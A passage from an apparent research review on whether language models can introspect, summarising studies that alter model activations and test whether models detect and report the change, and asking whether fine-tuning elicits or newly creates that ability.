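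Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, went further by including a condition with neither a cue nor a question about the model's internal state. In the main part of the study, he altered the activity of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked whether their computation had changed. He compared their reports with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing. In random pairs of one altered run and one sham run, the altered run received the higher detection score 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

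The uncued condition ran but produced no complete pairs of an altered run and its matching sham run, so the study could not score it. The study compares such pairs because a model may say that something seems wrong even when nobody has altered it. If it did so in 3% of both altered and sham runs, its remarks would not be evidence of introspection, even if some of them sounded convincing.

The result leaves open whether models ever report internal changes spontaneously. It also does not show that larger models would fail when asked, since both Lindsey and Macar and colleagues found detection in mostly larger models, using different kinds of injection and prompt.

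### Telling elicitation from acquisition

A test before training is most useful when it takes the same form as the test afterwards. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before fine-tuning, when the models stated their confidence in words, to 0.73 afterwards, when a trained linear probe measured it. Some of the increase may come from the change of method, so the difference does not show how much the models learned.

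Asking only a yes-or-no question can also miss what a model already reports in other ways. In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer to the detection question every time, but stated lower confidence in that answer when its activity had been altered. The chance of telling an altered run from a sham run by the stated confidence was 64.7%. A tester who recorded only the answer would have found nothing before training and might have credited any later improvement entirely to training.

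Ferrara also fine-tuned one model to report alterations. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, even though the alterations were in directions it had not trained on. Linear probes could detect the alterations in two models without this fine-tuning, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. He concludes that the information was present and that the models failed to put it into words. If so, fine-tuning may have taught the model to do that, which would make the new reports an acquired ability.

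Finding the information with a probe does not show that a model has a latent ability to report it. Using a probe, Rubin and colleagues identified the altered sentence with 37.2% accuracy in an untrained network, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. An untrained network cannot answer the question, but the alteration still leaves traces in later activity that a probe can learn to read.

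Improvement on a task in a different format can show that training affected more than one kind of answer. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama-1B to locate injections and raised its accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6% (guessing gives 10%). They describe this as unlocking an existing capacity, and report that training also helped models compare the strengths of two injections. But two trained versions of Llama-1B scored 47.8% and 52.2% on this comparison task, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so this model showed little sign of a general ability despite its large gain on the trained task.

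Confidence training can be just as narrow. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), models learned either to rate their confidence in one answer or to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Improvement on one task did not carry over to the other. The models may still have had a common signal of uncertainty that training taught them to use in only one format. A failure to transfer is therefore weaker evidence about whether a shared ability exists than successful transfer would be.

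Researchers can also intervene on a model before any task training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three instruction-trained models which of ten words had an altered internal state, or whether none had. When they replaced the output of 32 attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, with output from an unaltered run, the models became more likely to answer "none". Redirecting one or two heads in a later layer often changed which word the models named. The released models already had these connections, although the developers' training may have created them.

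Interventions are especially important after training, because a model can learn to give accurate reports without using the state it reports on. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report how active a particular neuron was. After ordinary supervised training, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often did not match the new value, particularly for neurons in late layers. The models had apparently learned to predict the value from other activity that usually accompanied it.

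To prevent this, they trained the models on substituted values as well, minimising

w · (error on natural values) + (1 − w) · (error on substituted values) + β · (drift from the original model),

where w and β set the importance of each part. The reports then followed the substituted values much better and stayed accurate on natural ones. The skill carried over to neurons' activity at other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers left out of training. A general ability to report on neurons would probably have carried over further, so this one looks mostly acquired.

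Training also had to change the activity the model was reporting on. Tang and colleagues switched the adapter off while a supervised model read the text, then switched it back on for the question. The model's reports stayed accurate on natural values but no longer followed substituted ones, even for neurons in early layers.
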